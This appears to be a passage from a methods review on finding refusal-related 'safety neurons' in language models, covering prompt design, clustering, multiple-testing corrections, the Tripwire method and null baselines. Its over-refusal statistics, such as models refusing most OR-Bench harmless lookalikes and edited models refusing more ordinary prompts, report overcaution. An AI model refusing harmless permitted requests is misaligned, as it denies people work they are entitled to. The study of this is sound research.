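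Even perfect twins differ in the word that makes one of them harmful, and a neuron may respond to that word alone. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, separated words from prompts with a crossed design. They took 24 pairs of a harm word and a neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden", and appended every word to each of 96 prompts. The difference in the model's hidden state just before its answer then splits into parts:

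$$D_{pw}=\mu+A_p+B_w+I_{pw}$$

The shared part μ is the same for all prompts p and word pairs w, while $A_p$ depends on the prompt, $B_w$ on the word pair and $I_{pw}$ on their combination. In Qwen3.5-4B, the shared part made up 30 per cent of the squared difference, the prompt part 32, the word part 15 and the combination 23. When the team estimated the shared part from some prompts and words and tested it on others, the shift had the expected sign in 95 per cent of cases.

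In the same study, adding one unrelated harm word to the end of a prompt raised the refusal rate in all eight models, by 10 to 49 percentage points. Neurons that respond to alarming words may therefore contribute to refusal, and so matter for safety, even though they don't measure whether the request is harmful.

Harmless prompts that look harmful break the correlation between alarming words and harm. XSTest is a hand-written set of these prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, along with unsafe counterparts. OR-Bench has about 80,000 automatically generated ones, including a hard subset of 1,319, as well as 655 toxic prompts for comparison. In tests by Wang, Wei and colleagues, classifiers flagged 40 to 80 per cent of the safe XSTest prompts as malicious.

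Eswar and colleagues show why matched pairs alone are not enough. They switched off selected units in Llama-3.1-8B to make it refuse more hateful and criminal requests. The edited model refused at most 8 per cent of the matched harmless prompts, but its refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset rose from 30 per cent to between 57 and 88 per cent.

But models often refuse lookalikes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5-4B refused 89 per cent of the OR-Bench hard subset. Comparing harmful prompts with these lookalikes would mostly compare refused prompts with other refused prompts, and would miss neurons that trigger refusal. Some lookalikes are also borderline. If a tenth of the "harmless" prompts are in fact harmful, the expected difference due to harmfulness shrinks by a tenth.

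Using several sources for each class keeps the contrast from measuring one dataset's style instead of harmfulness. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained classifiers on Alpaca and one of two malicious datasets. When tested on AdvBench, the classifiers correctly labelled between 0.4 and 43 per cent of the prompts as malicious. Li and colleagues likewise found that a differently sourced prompt set selected more distinct units. The main drawback is the extra work, because each dataset defines and categorizes harm in its own way.

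A quick way to check any of these remedies is to train a word-count classifier on the prompts. If it separates harmful from harmless almost perfectly on unseen prompts, the sets are still badly matched. Its accuracy will rarely fall to 50 per cent, since harmful requests use some words more often.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

In the usual contrast, the model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and answers nearly all the harmless ones, so a neuron that detects harm gets the same score as one that prepares a refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by also collecting harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses. They found the centre of the model's activations for each of the two ordinary groups, refused harmful prompts and answered harmless prompts, and then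 measured which centre the exceptions were closer to.

The result depended on the token position. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful prompts that the model answered were closer to refused harmful prompts. At the last token of the whole input, after the markers that the chat format adds, they were closer to answered harmless prompts. Refused harmless prompts likewise grouped by harmfulness at the first position and by refusal at the second. In Llama 2, a harmfulness direction computed at the first position and a refusal direction computed at the second had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

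*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises the objection to the clustering result that the model may have misclassified the exceptions, so that its activations at the later token still track its own classification of harmfulness. The punctuation problem that Chang and colleagues found affects the earlier token. If both groups of harmful prompts tend to end in a word, their activations at that token will be close together for that reason alone.

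A causal test gives stronger evidence. Zhao, Huang and colleagues added a question to each prompt asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless prompts from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This change in the model's judgement of harm would be hard to explain if the harmfulness direction encoded only punctuation.

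These experiments concern directions that combine many neurons, but the same four groups can be used to score each neuron. Let HR be its mean activation on harmful prompts that the model refuses, HA on harmful prompts that it answers, BR on harmless (benign) prompts that it refuses, and BA on harmless prompts that it answers. Then

$$\text{harm effect}=\tfrac12\big[(HR-BR)+(HA-BA)\big]$$

$$\text{refusal effect}=\tfrac12\big[(HR-HA)+(BR-BA)\big]$$

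The usual contrast measures HR − BA, which is the sum of the two effects. Three hypothetical neurons show how much information about the separate effects can be lost in that sum.

| Neuron | HR | HA | BR | BA | Usual contrast | Harm effect | Refusal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Q | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

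Neuron P follows harmfulness and neuron Q follows refusal. Neuron R is active only when a prompt is harmful and the model refuses it, so the effects of harmfulness and refusal on R should not be interpreted separately. A claim about detecting harm needs neurons like P, and a claim about producing refusals needs neurons like Q or R.

With four equal groups, this design is as precise as the usual one for the same total number of prompts, but equal groups are hard to fill. If 400 prompts divide into 180, 20, 20 and 180, the standard error is two-thirds larger than with 100 in each. The groups also have to be formed again for every model, because models refuse different prompts. Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, refused only 13 per cent of a set of OR-Bench prompts that most of the models tested by Zhang and colleagues refused.

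A model may comply with a prompt once and refuse it the next time, so one response is not enough to assign the prompt to a group. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sampled 25 responses to each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. It kept a prompt only if at least 80 per cent of the responses clearly refused or at least 80 per cent clearly complied.

The design also has a more basic limit, which is that researchers choose whether a prompt is harmful but can't choose whether the model refuses it. The harmful prompts a model answers are probably milder or more obscure than those it refuses, and the harmless prompts it refuses contain more alarming words than those it answers. The measured effect of refusal therefore includes some of these differences. Matching prompts within each group reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

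### Why 200 prompts can be worth only 42

The standard error formula assumes that prompts are drawn independently. But prompts about the same kind of harm, or built from the same template, tend to activate a neuron similarly, so the twentieth prompt about drugs adds much less information than the first prompt about fraud.

Write a neuron's activation as an overall mean, plus a category effect with variance $\sigma_u^2$, plus variation between prompts in the same category with variance $\sigma_e^2$. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance $s^2=\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2$ that lies between categories. For k categories of m prompts each, the variance of the average is

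$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{km}=\frac{s^2}{km}\,\big[1+(m-1)\times ICC\big]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. With 200 prompts in 10 categories of 20 and an ICC of 0.2, it is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The prompts then carry as much information as about 42 independent ones (200/4.8), and the true standard error is 2.2 times the naive one. If both prompt sets are clustered this way, a difference that seemed to be three standard errors from zero is only 1.4 from zero, and its p-value rises from 0.003 to nearly 0.2.

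Adding prompts to the same ten categories hardly helps, because no number of them can be equivalent to more than k/ICC = 50 independent prompts. Spreading the original 200 over 40 categories of five would make them equivalent to 111. The ICC differs between neurons and will be high for one that responds to only one kind of harm. Such neurons may be common, since Eswar and colleagues found that different harm categories selected largely different units.

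The bootstrap is the usual way to estimate uncertainty without a formula. It draws many new datasets from the existing one, with replacement, and recomputes the result for each. If it draws single prompts, every new dataset contains roughly 20 prompts from each of the same ten categories, so the estimated variance omits the term $\sigma_u^2/k$. A new study of harmful requests in general could include other categories. To imitate that, the bootstrap has to draw ten whole categories with replacement and keep all the prompts in each. Category averages have variance $\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2/m$, and dividing by k gives the formula above.

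Chang and colleagues measured how closely differences in an internal refusal signal between two models follow differences in how often the models refuse. When they resampled whole groups of prompts that share a last token, the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.457 to 0.539. That is more than five times as wide as the interval they got for a closely related estimate by resampling single prompts.

Resampling should keep each matched pair of prompts together. If prompts share both templates and categories, a cautious researcher can resample once by template and once by category, then report the wider interval. Two or three sources are too few to resample, so researchers should report results separately for each source. Even ten categories give only a rough interval, which tends to be slightly too narrow.

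### Choices that change the score

The token at which researchers read the activation affects what they find. Zhang and colleagues compared two positions in Qwen3.5-4B. At the harm word, 70 to 88 per cent of the squared difference was specific to the word, and it barely predicted refusal. Just before the answer, the shared part was larger than the word part and predicted refusal much better. The last token of the instruction suits a claim about harm detection, provided the prompts end alike, and the last token of the input suits a claim about refusal. The later position does not fully remove the punctuation problem, since Chang and colleagues found that the instruction's last token still explained 19 to 57 per cent of the variation in their refusal direction there.

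Averaging a neuron's activation over all tokens makes the result depend on prompt length. A neuron that reaches 10 on one token and is 0 on the rest averages 1.0 over a ten-token prompt and 0.25 over a forty-token one. Taking the peak instead, as Behrouzi and colleagues do, creates the opposite bias, because a longer prompt has more tokens that could produce a high value. If a neuron's activation were normally distributed noise, independent at each token, its expected peak would be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean over ten tokens and 2.2 over forty. Both methods therefore need harmful and harmless prompts of similar length.

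The harmful and harmless prompts should use the same chat template, the one the model was trained with. This template consists of the markers and standing instructions that surround a user's message. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that removing the markers after the instruction makes models refuse harmful requests much less often. Selecting units without those markers therefore means studying a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

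Raw activations favour neurons with large values and do not compare well across models. In Zhang and colleagues' models, the size of the average shift caused by a harm word ranged from 0.9 to 42.6. Dividing by the standard deviation solves this, but the result then depends on how varied the prompts are. A harmless set built from one template gives small standard deviations, which inflate the effect sizes. *Tripwire* ranks neurons by the probability that a random harmful prompt activates them more than a random harmless one. This score does not depend on scale and is less sensitive to outliers, but narrow prompt sets inflate it too.

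### Splitting prompts into identification and confirmation sets

A random split of the prompts is easy to make, but it is a weak test because the same sources and kinds of request appear on both sides. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* uses such a split, with a quarter of the prompts held out for testing. A neuron that responds to the style of AdvBench will pass this test. A confirmation set needs sources and categories that were not used to select the neurons.

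Suppose a researcher has four sources of harmful prompts, each with ten prompts in each of ten harm categories. Holding out one source and three categories divides the 400 prompts into four blocks:

| | Seven identification categories | Three new categories |
|---|---|---|
| Three identification sources | 210 prompts, for selecting neurons | 90 prompts, for testing new kinds of harm |
| One new source | 70 prompts, for testing new wording | 30 prompts, for testing both at once |

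The steps are as follows.

1. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates across sources, since public prompt lists borrow from one another.
2. Sort all prompts into one common set of categories.
3. Record whether the model reliably refuses or answers each prompt.
4. Draw the held-out source and categories at random, and keep twins, paraphrases and prompts from one template on the same side. The harmless prompts need the same treatment, including a held-out source and some lookalikes in every block.
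5. Choose the token, the score and the cut-off using the identification block only.
6. Measure the selected neurons once on each of the other blocks.

If the neurons' differences shrink on the new source but not on the new categories, the differences probably depended on wording. The reverse pattern suggests the neurons respond to particular kinds of harm.

Prompts whose source and category were both held out provide the best test of a general claim, but there are few of them. Rotating which sources and categories are held out makes better use of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues did this by dividing both their prompts and their words into four parts and always testing on combinations in which both were new. But each rotation selects its own list of neurons, so the result shows how well the selection procedure works. A developer who wants to freeze one particular list still has to test that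 list on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

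## Correcting for testing hundreds of thousands of neurons

Llama-2-7B has 352,256 feed-forward neurons. If a researcher tests each one for a difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the usual 5 per cent level, about 17,600 will pass by chance even if no neuron truly differs. Better prompts do not reduce these false positives, because they come from the number of tests. Statisticians have several standard corrections for this, all of which take little computation. But most neurons do respond at least slightly differently to the two kinds of prompt, and the corrections do not remove real differences.

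### Bonferroni, Benjamini–Hochberg and shuffled labels

For Llama-2-7B, the Bonferroni correction behind the genome-wide threshold in genetics gives a p-value limit of

$$\frac{0.05}{352{,}256}\approx1.4\times10^{-7}$$

To pass the Bonferroni correction, a neuron's mean difference must be about 5.3 standard errors from zero, compared with 2.0 in a single test. The correction controls the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive in the whole list, but it misses many real differences of three or four standard errors.

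Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a more lenient method in 1995. Their procedure, BH for short, controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the units declared significant. At an FDR of 5 per cent, a list of 1,000 neurons should contain about 50 false ones or fewer on average. For m tests and a target of α, the steps are:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
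2. Compare the kth smallest with a limit of kα/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Declare the neurons with the k smallest p-values significant.

Suppose five neurons have p-values of 0.001, 0.024, 0.028, 0.035 and 0.60. With α = 0.05, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The fourth p-value is below its limit and the fifth is not, so the first four neurons pass, including the one at 0.024, which is above its own limit of 0.02. Bonferroni applies the limit of 0.01 to all five and keeps only the first.

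If m neurons are tested with a p-value cut-off of t, at most about mt neurons with no true difference will pass. If R neurons pass in total, false positives make up at most about mt/R of them. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure uses the highest cut-off that keeps this ratio at or below the chosen limit, α.

Label permutation replaces the formulas with a simulation. The researcher keeps the recorded activations, randomly reassigns the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among the prompts, and recomputes every neuron's t-statistic. Any differences between the two groups are now due to chance. The researcher records the largest t-statistic, repeats the shuffle perhaps 1,000 times, and sets the threshold at the value that the largest statistic exceeds in only 5 per cent of the shuffles. Dudbridge and Gusnanto derived their genetic threshold in much the same way.

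Using the largest statistic also saves a lot of computation, because a separate permutation test for each neuron would need about seven million shuffles to reach a p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. The shuffling has to follow the structure of the prompt set, so the researcher swaps labels within each pair if the prompts are matched, or changes the labels of whole categories together if they are clustered.

### What correlated neurons do to each method

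Neurons in the same layer receive the same input, so many of their activations rise and fall together. The Bonferroni correction is still valid when activations are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary. If all neurons came in groups of ten identical copies, there would be only about 35,000 distinct tests, and a cut-off of 4.8 standard errors would be enough. A permutation test gives the lower cut-off automatically, because shuffling the labels preserves the correlations between neurons.

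BH keeps its guarantee when the tests are independent and under certain kinds of positive dependence. For any other dependence, the Benjamini–Yekutieli version divides α by

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1m\approx\ln m+0.58$$

*Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) uses this version to test 6,320 possible connections among 80 neurons, which makes the divisor about 9.3. For Llama-2-7B the divisor would be 13.3, so a target of 5 per cent would become 0.37 per cent.

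Even when BH's guarantee holds, a single study can contain many false findings, because the guarantee concerns the average over many studies. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, simulated sets of 10,000 datasets with 10,000 features each, in which no feature truly differed between two groups. BH at 5 per cent found nothing in more than 95 per cent of the datasets, as it should. But when the features were as correlated as in real biological data, some of the remaining datasets produced false findings for up to 20 per cent of all features. In real metabolite data with shuffled labels and only about 65 features, false findings occasionally reached about 85 per cent of features.

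Thousands of significant neurons can all be false findings when their activations are strongly correlated, and someone who has run a single study cannot tell whether it is one of the unlucky ones. In Kanduri and colleagues' comparison, Bonferroni and similar methods produced few false findings but detected the fewest real effects. Benjamini–Yekutieli and a resampling method fell between those methods and Benjamini–Hochberg on both measures.

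Bonferroni and BH also depend on correct p-values. If prompts cluster as in the earlier example, with a design effect of 4.8, the naive standard errors are too small by a factor of 2.2. BH would then declare about a quarter of all neurons significant even if no neuron responded differently to harmful requests in general.

### A running example in which half the neurons pass

A simple model shows what happens when the p-values are right and nearly every neuron differs a little. Suppose that

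- each neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 1 from prompt to prompt;
- the true mean differences follow a normal distribution across neurons, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3;
- the researcher has 200 independent prompts on each side.

The standard error of each mean difference is $\sqrt{1/200+1/200}=0.1$. A measured difference is the true difference plus noise, so the measured differences have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.1^2}\approx0.316$ across neurons. Many neurons differ slightly and a few differ a lot, but there is no distinct group of safety neurons.

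BH at 5 per cent selects about 167,000 neurons as significant, 47 per cent of the total. Its cut-off is a p-value of about 0.0237, which corresponds to a measured difference of 0.23. If no neuron truly differed, about 8,350 would pass this cut-off by chance, which is 5 per cent of 167,000.

BH is working correctly here. No neuron in the model has a true difference of exactly zero, so none of the 167,000 is strictly a false positive, and only about one in 400 has a measured difference with the wrong sign. But the list doesn't help a developer decide which neurons to freeze, and collecting more data makes it longer.

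| Prompts per side | Standard error | Pass uncorrected 5% test | Pass BH at 5% | Pass Bonferroni at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 28% | 13% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 0.10 | 54% | 47% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 84% | 83% | 58% |

With enough prompts, nearly every neuron would pass even a Bonferroni-corrected test. The number of "significant" neurons therefore depends largely on the size of the prompt set and does not measure how many neurons are involved in safety.

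### Testing for more than a nonzero difference

One solution is to test whether a neuron's difference is larger than some minimum, δ₀, instead of larger than zero. For a measured difference d, the p-value of this minimum-effect test is approximately

$$p=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{|d|-\delta_0}{SE}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the running example, 9.6 per cent of neurons have a true difference of more than half a standard deviation. With δ₀ = 0.5, BH identifies about 0.8 per cent of all neurons, roughly 3,000, from 200 prompts a side, and about 5 per cent from 2,000. As the number of prompts grows, the share approaches 9.6 per cent and stops there. The weakness of the method is that someone has to choose δ₀, preferably before seeing the data, and nobody has a theory of how large a difference a safety neuron should show.

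Researchers sometimes apply a minimum effect without a test. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) selects neurons whose measured effect size is above 1.0. In the running example, about 275 neurons would pass that cut-off, but only about 150 have a true difference that large. The study uses effect size because a single extreme prompt can inflate a neuron's mean difference. But its final set also includes every neuron that passes a separate cut-off on magnitude, so it can still contain neurons with inflated differences.

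The usual test assumes that, for a neuron of no interest, the measured difference divided by its standard error has a standard deviation of 1. The statistician Bradley Efron's empirical null instead estimates that ratio's centre and standard deviation from the bulk of the measured neurons, so a neuron has to stand out from the others to be selected. In the running example, the estimated standard deviation would be 3.16. Because all the neurons in the example come from one normal distribution, the method would find essentially nothing.

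That is a sensible result for a model with no distinct group of safety neurons. If the network also contained 500 neurons with a true difference of 2.0, their measured differences would lie about 6.3 of the wider standard deviations from zero, enough to pass even a Bonferroni correction. However, the method assumes that most neurons are of no interest. If thousands of neurons each contributed a little to refusal, they would widen the estimated null distribution, and the method would miss them.

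Neither method tests whether a neuron responds to harmfulness or to some other difference between the prompts. A neuron that responds to question marks may differ greatly in activation between harmful and harmless prompts and be an outlier among the neurons tested. Removing such neurons requires a specificity filter, such as the exam-question check in *Tripwire*.

### How Tripwire selects neurons

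*Tripwire*, from August 2026, combines several of these ideas and is unusual among safety-neuron papers in correcting for multiple tests. Zhao and colleagues take their harmful prompts from HarmBench and their harmless ones from Alpaca. A neuron becomes a candidate if it meets three conditions:

1. Its mean on harmful prompts, $\mu_h$, is higher than its mean on harmless ones, $\mu_s$.
2. Its difference is significant in a Welch t-test, which allows the two groups to have different standard deviations, after BH at 5 per cent across all neurons in all layers.
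3. It passes the filter based on MMLU exam questions. With $\mu_u$ as its mean on those questions, the condition is

$$\rho=\frac{\mu_u-\mu_s}{\mu_h-\mu_s}\le0.5$$

The team then ranks the candidates by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt activates the neuron more than a random harmless one, and keeps a fixed number of the top-ranked neurons. For the three smaller models, it keeps 1,000 or 2,500. The team fixes the number because almost every neuron's activation differs significantly, in the statistical sense, between the two groups of prompts, much as in the running example.

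Most of the selected neurons are in the middle and upper layers, and hardly any are in the early ones. With 2,500 neurons and the detector in use, the average success rate of attacks on Llama-2-7B fell from 43.0 to 1.1 per cent. The model's score on the MT-Bench chat questions fell from 4.94 to 4.68 out of ten.

Zhao and colleagues tested the selection method by removing the detector and comparing their neurons with neurons chosen by a linear probe's weights. They held each set permanently at its average activation on harmful prompts. The table shows their results for the stricter of two probe cut-offs and for the larger Tripwire set.

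| Model (original MT-Bench score) | Selection | Neurons | Successful attacks | MT-Bench score | Ordinary prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (4.94) | Probe | 3,589 | 3.3% | 4.23 | 8.8% |
| | Tripwire | 2,503 | 0.8% | 4.31 | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (6.60) | Probe | 10,811 | 0.1% | 4.08 | 50.0% |
| | Tripwire | 2,500 | 0.3% | 4.85 | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (7.40) | Probe | 9,664 | 2.6% | 5.50 | 12.5% |
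| | Tripwire | 2,502 | 1.7% | 5.87 | 12.5% |

The paper concludes that controlling the FDR and filtering for specificity directly improve the balance between safety and usefulness. Differences in set size weaken the evidence for this. The probe sets are larger, about four times larger in two of the models, and holding more neurons fixed should do more damage however they were chosen. On Llama-2-7B, where the sizes are closest, Tripwire blocked more attacks but also refused more ordinary prompts. A fairer test would compare sets of equal size and remove one filter at a time.

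### Whether the FDR guarantee survives filtering

BH limits the expected share of false positives in the whole list of significant neurons, but not necessarily in a part of the list that a researcher selects afterward. Suppose 10,000 neurons are significant under BH, of which 500 have no true difference and the other 9,500 are all less active on harmful prompts. By chance, about 250 of the 500 will appear more active on harmful prompts. If the researcher keeps only the neurons that appear more active on harmful prompts, about 250 will remain, and all of them will be false positives.

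Geneticists have a milder form of this problem when they run BH and then pick the genes with the largest estimated effects. Ebrahimpoor and Goeman (2021), in *Inflated false discovery rate due to volcano plots*, explain that an estimate can be large because the true effect is large or because the measurement is noisy, so picking the largest estimates favours noisy genes. They repeatedly drew six patients and six healthy people from a gene-activity dataset and checked the selected genes against the remaining people. In one draw, 17 per cent of the selected genes failed the check, compared with an expected rate of 4.5 per cent. The gene with the largest estimated effect failed in 16 per cent of draws. A researcher who ran BH on neurons and then ranked them by raw mean difference would have the same problem.

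Tripwire's final ranking largely avoids this. Ebrahimpoor and Goeman point out that shortening a list by p-value is generally safe, and ranking by AUROC comes close to that. If activations are normally distributed and there are n prompts on each side,

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

where t is the Welch t-statistic. Because n is the same for every neuron, the two rankings agree. They can differ when activations are far from normal.

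The filters for direction and for exam questions have no such justification. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, propose a corrected procedure for a filter chosen in advance. It replaces R, the number of significant neurons, with the number that also survive the filter:

$$\widehat{\text{FDP}}(t)=\frac{m\,t}{\text{neurons with }p\le t\text{ that survive the filter}}$$

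The researcher uses the largest cut-off t for which this estimate is at or below the target. If a filter kept a third of the significant neurons in the running example at every cut-off, the p-value limit would fall from 0.0237 to about 0.0065, and about 46,000 neurons would remain. Katsevich and colleagues prove that the method works under certain conditions on the filter and the dependence between tests. They also note that family-wise control still holds after any filter, because if a list probably contains no false positives, any part of it probably contains none either. Ebrahimpoor and Goeman describe closed testing, which gives an upper limit on the share of false positives in any subset, even one the researcher picks after seeing the data.

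These repairs would probably change little for Tripwire. In the running example, the 2,500 neurons with the largest positive differences all have measured differences above 0.77, nearly eight standard errors, and p-values below about 10⁻¹⁴. They would easily pass Bonferroni. The BH step does not affect which of them make the list, because the selection depends almost entirely on the fixed budget.

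The more serious problem is that the procedure counts a selected neuron as a false positive only if its mean activation is the same on HarmBench and Alpaca prompts. The paper describes the procedure as limiting the fraction of wrongly selected neurons, but a neuron that tracks punctuation or prompt length does differ between these datasets, so it counts as a correct discovery even if it has nothing to do with safety.

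### Why a "z above 2" rule always finds a few per cent

The cut-off that Meng and colleagues use, a z-score above 2 for the absolute mean difference, passes a few per cent of neurons even in pure noise, and the arithmetic shows how little the data matter. If the measured differences are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their absolute values have

$$\text{mean}=\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.798\,\sigma,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\sigma\sqrt{1-2/\pi}\approx0.603\,\sigma$$

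The cut-off is therefore 0.798σ + 2 × 0.603σ = 2.004σ, and 4.5 per cent of a normal distribution lies beyond it, counting both tails. The rule would select about 15,900 neurons if applied to all of Llama-2-7B at once. This share does not depend on σ, so the rule selects the same number of neurons from the running example as from pure noise.

Other distributions give similar figures. If the absolute differences followed an exponential distribution, 5.0 per cent would pass. If they followed a log-normal distribution with a much longer tail (its logarithm having a standard deviation of 1.5), 2.1 per cent would pass. Behrouzi and colleagues also set their probe-weight cut-off relative to the other neurons in a layer, so it will usually select some neurons whatever the data contain.

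### Dead salmon and computational nulls

A researcher can show that this kind of rule produces false positives by running it on data that contain no effect. In the best-known demonstration, from neuroscience, Bennett and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Without correction for multiple comparisons, their analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. As part of the remedy, it recommends running the same pipeline on a computational null, which is a comparison system or dataset known to lack the effect.

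The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail, and each has a counterpart in the search for safety neurons:

- **Estimation error.** Results change with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or nobody has corrected for multiple tests. The 17,600 chance findings in Llama-2-7B belong here.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly. If refusal depended on small contributions from most of the network, no short list of neurons would describe it well.
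- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Two separate sets of neurons might each be enough to trigger refusal.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** A study measures one thing and reports another, for example when it presents a difference in activity as evidence that a neuron causes refusal.

Multiple-comparison correction addresses only part of the first problem, and computational nulls address much of the last. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four because more precise estimates do not remove it. Reducing it usually requires more varied interventions on the network.

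The paper's experiments show how much a null can change a conclusion. In one, the researchers trained linear probes on the language model BERT to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing. The researchers then gave the network random weights, trained new probes, and repeated this 100 times. No layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. This does not mean that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment, since the words of a review already carry much of the information and a random network passes some of it on. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks.

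The p-value for this comparison is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of null runs that score at least as high as the real one}}{B+1}$$

where B is the number of null runs. Twenty runs are enough to reach 0.048, and 100 can reach 0.0099.

Different nulls remove different things, so a study of safety neurons needs more than one.

| Null | What can still produce "safety neurons" |
|---|---|
| Shuffled harmful and harmless labels | Chance and the selection rule itself |
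| Harmless prompts from one source against harmless prompts from another | Differences in style, length and topic as well |
| The same prompts in a network with random weights | Differences in the words and punctuation, without any learned processing |
| The same prompts in the model before safety training | Everything the model learned from ordinary text |

The "z above 2" rule fails the first check because it selects about as many neurons with shuffled labels as with real ones. Top-k selection always returns k neurons, so the researcher should compare scores instead of counts. In the running example, the neuron in 2,500th place has a difference of about 0.77 with the real labels and 0.25 with shuffled ones, which rules out chance. If comparing Alpaca with another harmless collection also gave 0.77, the ranking would not be evidence that the neurons respond to harm.

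A random network is a useful check for the punctuation problem that Chang and colleagues found. Even with random weights, a neuron will respond differently to a full stop and to a word, so prompt sets that end differently will produce large mean differences in an untrained network. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that a random network is an easy baseline to beat, since any trained model processes language better than an untrained one.

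Neuroscientists already combine nulls in this way. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding neurons in mice that respond to particular behaviours, shifts the record of a mouse's behaviour in time relative to its brain activity, pairs one mouse's brain activity with a different mouse's behaviour, and simulates neurons that respond to nothing. It counts the false findings in each case and compares them with the nominal rate of one per 1,000 tests.

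*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) searched for neurons in language models linked to invented references. The study fitted a regression that gives most neurons a weight of zero, repeated the fit on 20 random half-samples, and kept neurons selected in more than 60 per cent of the fits. No neuron reached that level when the labels were permuted. This is good evidence that the result was not due to chance, but permuting labels cannot rule out that the neurons reflect some other difference between the groups being compared.

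### Knockoffs: a null for each feature

Knockoffs give each unit its own comparison, an artificial copy of that unit. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other units as the originals do, but they contain no additional information about the label. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies the method to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once.

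A classifier then receives the originals and the copies together. For feature j, the score is

$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight of the original and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight of its copy. If the original adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its copy, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below −τ therefore estimates how many useless features lie above τ. The procedure selects all features with a score of at least τ, using the smallest τ for which

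$$\frac{1+\text{number of features with }W_j\le-\tau}{\text{number of features with }W_j\ge\tau}\le q$$

Here q is the target FDR. Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. At a target FDR of 10 per cent, the method selected 129 of 512 features, with τ = 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

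The study concludes that about a quarter of the features carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious. The second claim does not follow, because a feature can also be rejected when the data are too weak to reveal its effect or when other features already carry the same information. The study reports that the selected features' average score is 5.4 times the average size of the rejected features' scores. Selecting for high scores always produces some gap, and even taking the top quarter of pure normal noise would give a ratio of about 2.

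The guarantee depends on making good copies, which requires knowing how the features are jointly distributed. Enkhbayar treated them as normally distributed, although sparse features are zero much of the time, and one of the highest-scoring features was active on only 5 per cent of the sentences. The 512 features were the most active of 32,768, so the results don't cover rarer ones. The experiment covered one layer and used one random seed, although new random copies could change the selection. It did not test whether changing the selected features alters the model's behaviour.

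This version of the method would be difficult to apply to safety neurons because it needs more prompts than units. A study with 400 prompts could test fewer than 400 of Llama-2-7B's neurons at a time. The method would also tend to leave out neurons that duplicate one another, which is suitable for building a compact monitor but not for freezing every neuron that contributes to refusal, as a developer might want to do.

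## Correcting the inflated differences of the selected neurons

Correcting for multiple testing affects which neurons are selected, but the selected neurons' measured differences remain too large on average. A neuron ranks near the top partly because it truly responds more to harmful prompts and partly because of chance in which prompts the study used. The largest of many estimates therefore tend to exceed the true effects, as Tan, Simon and Witten (2014) explain. This bias, known as the winner's curse, also inflated the significant results of small genetic studies.

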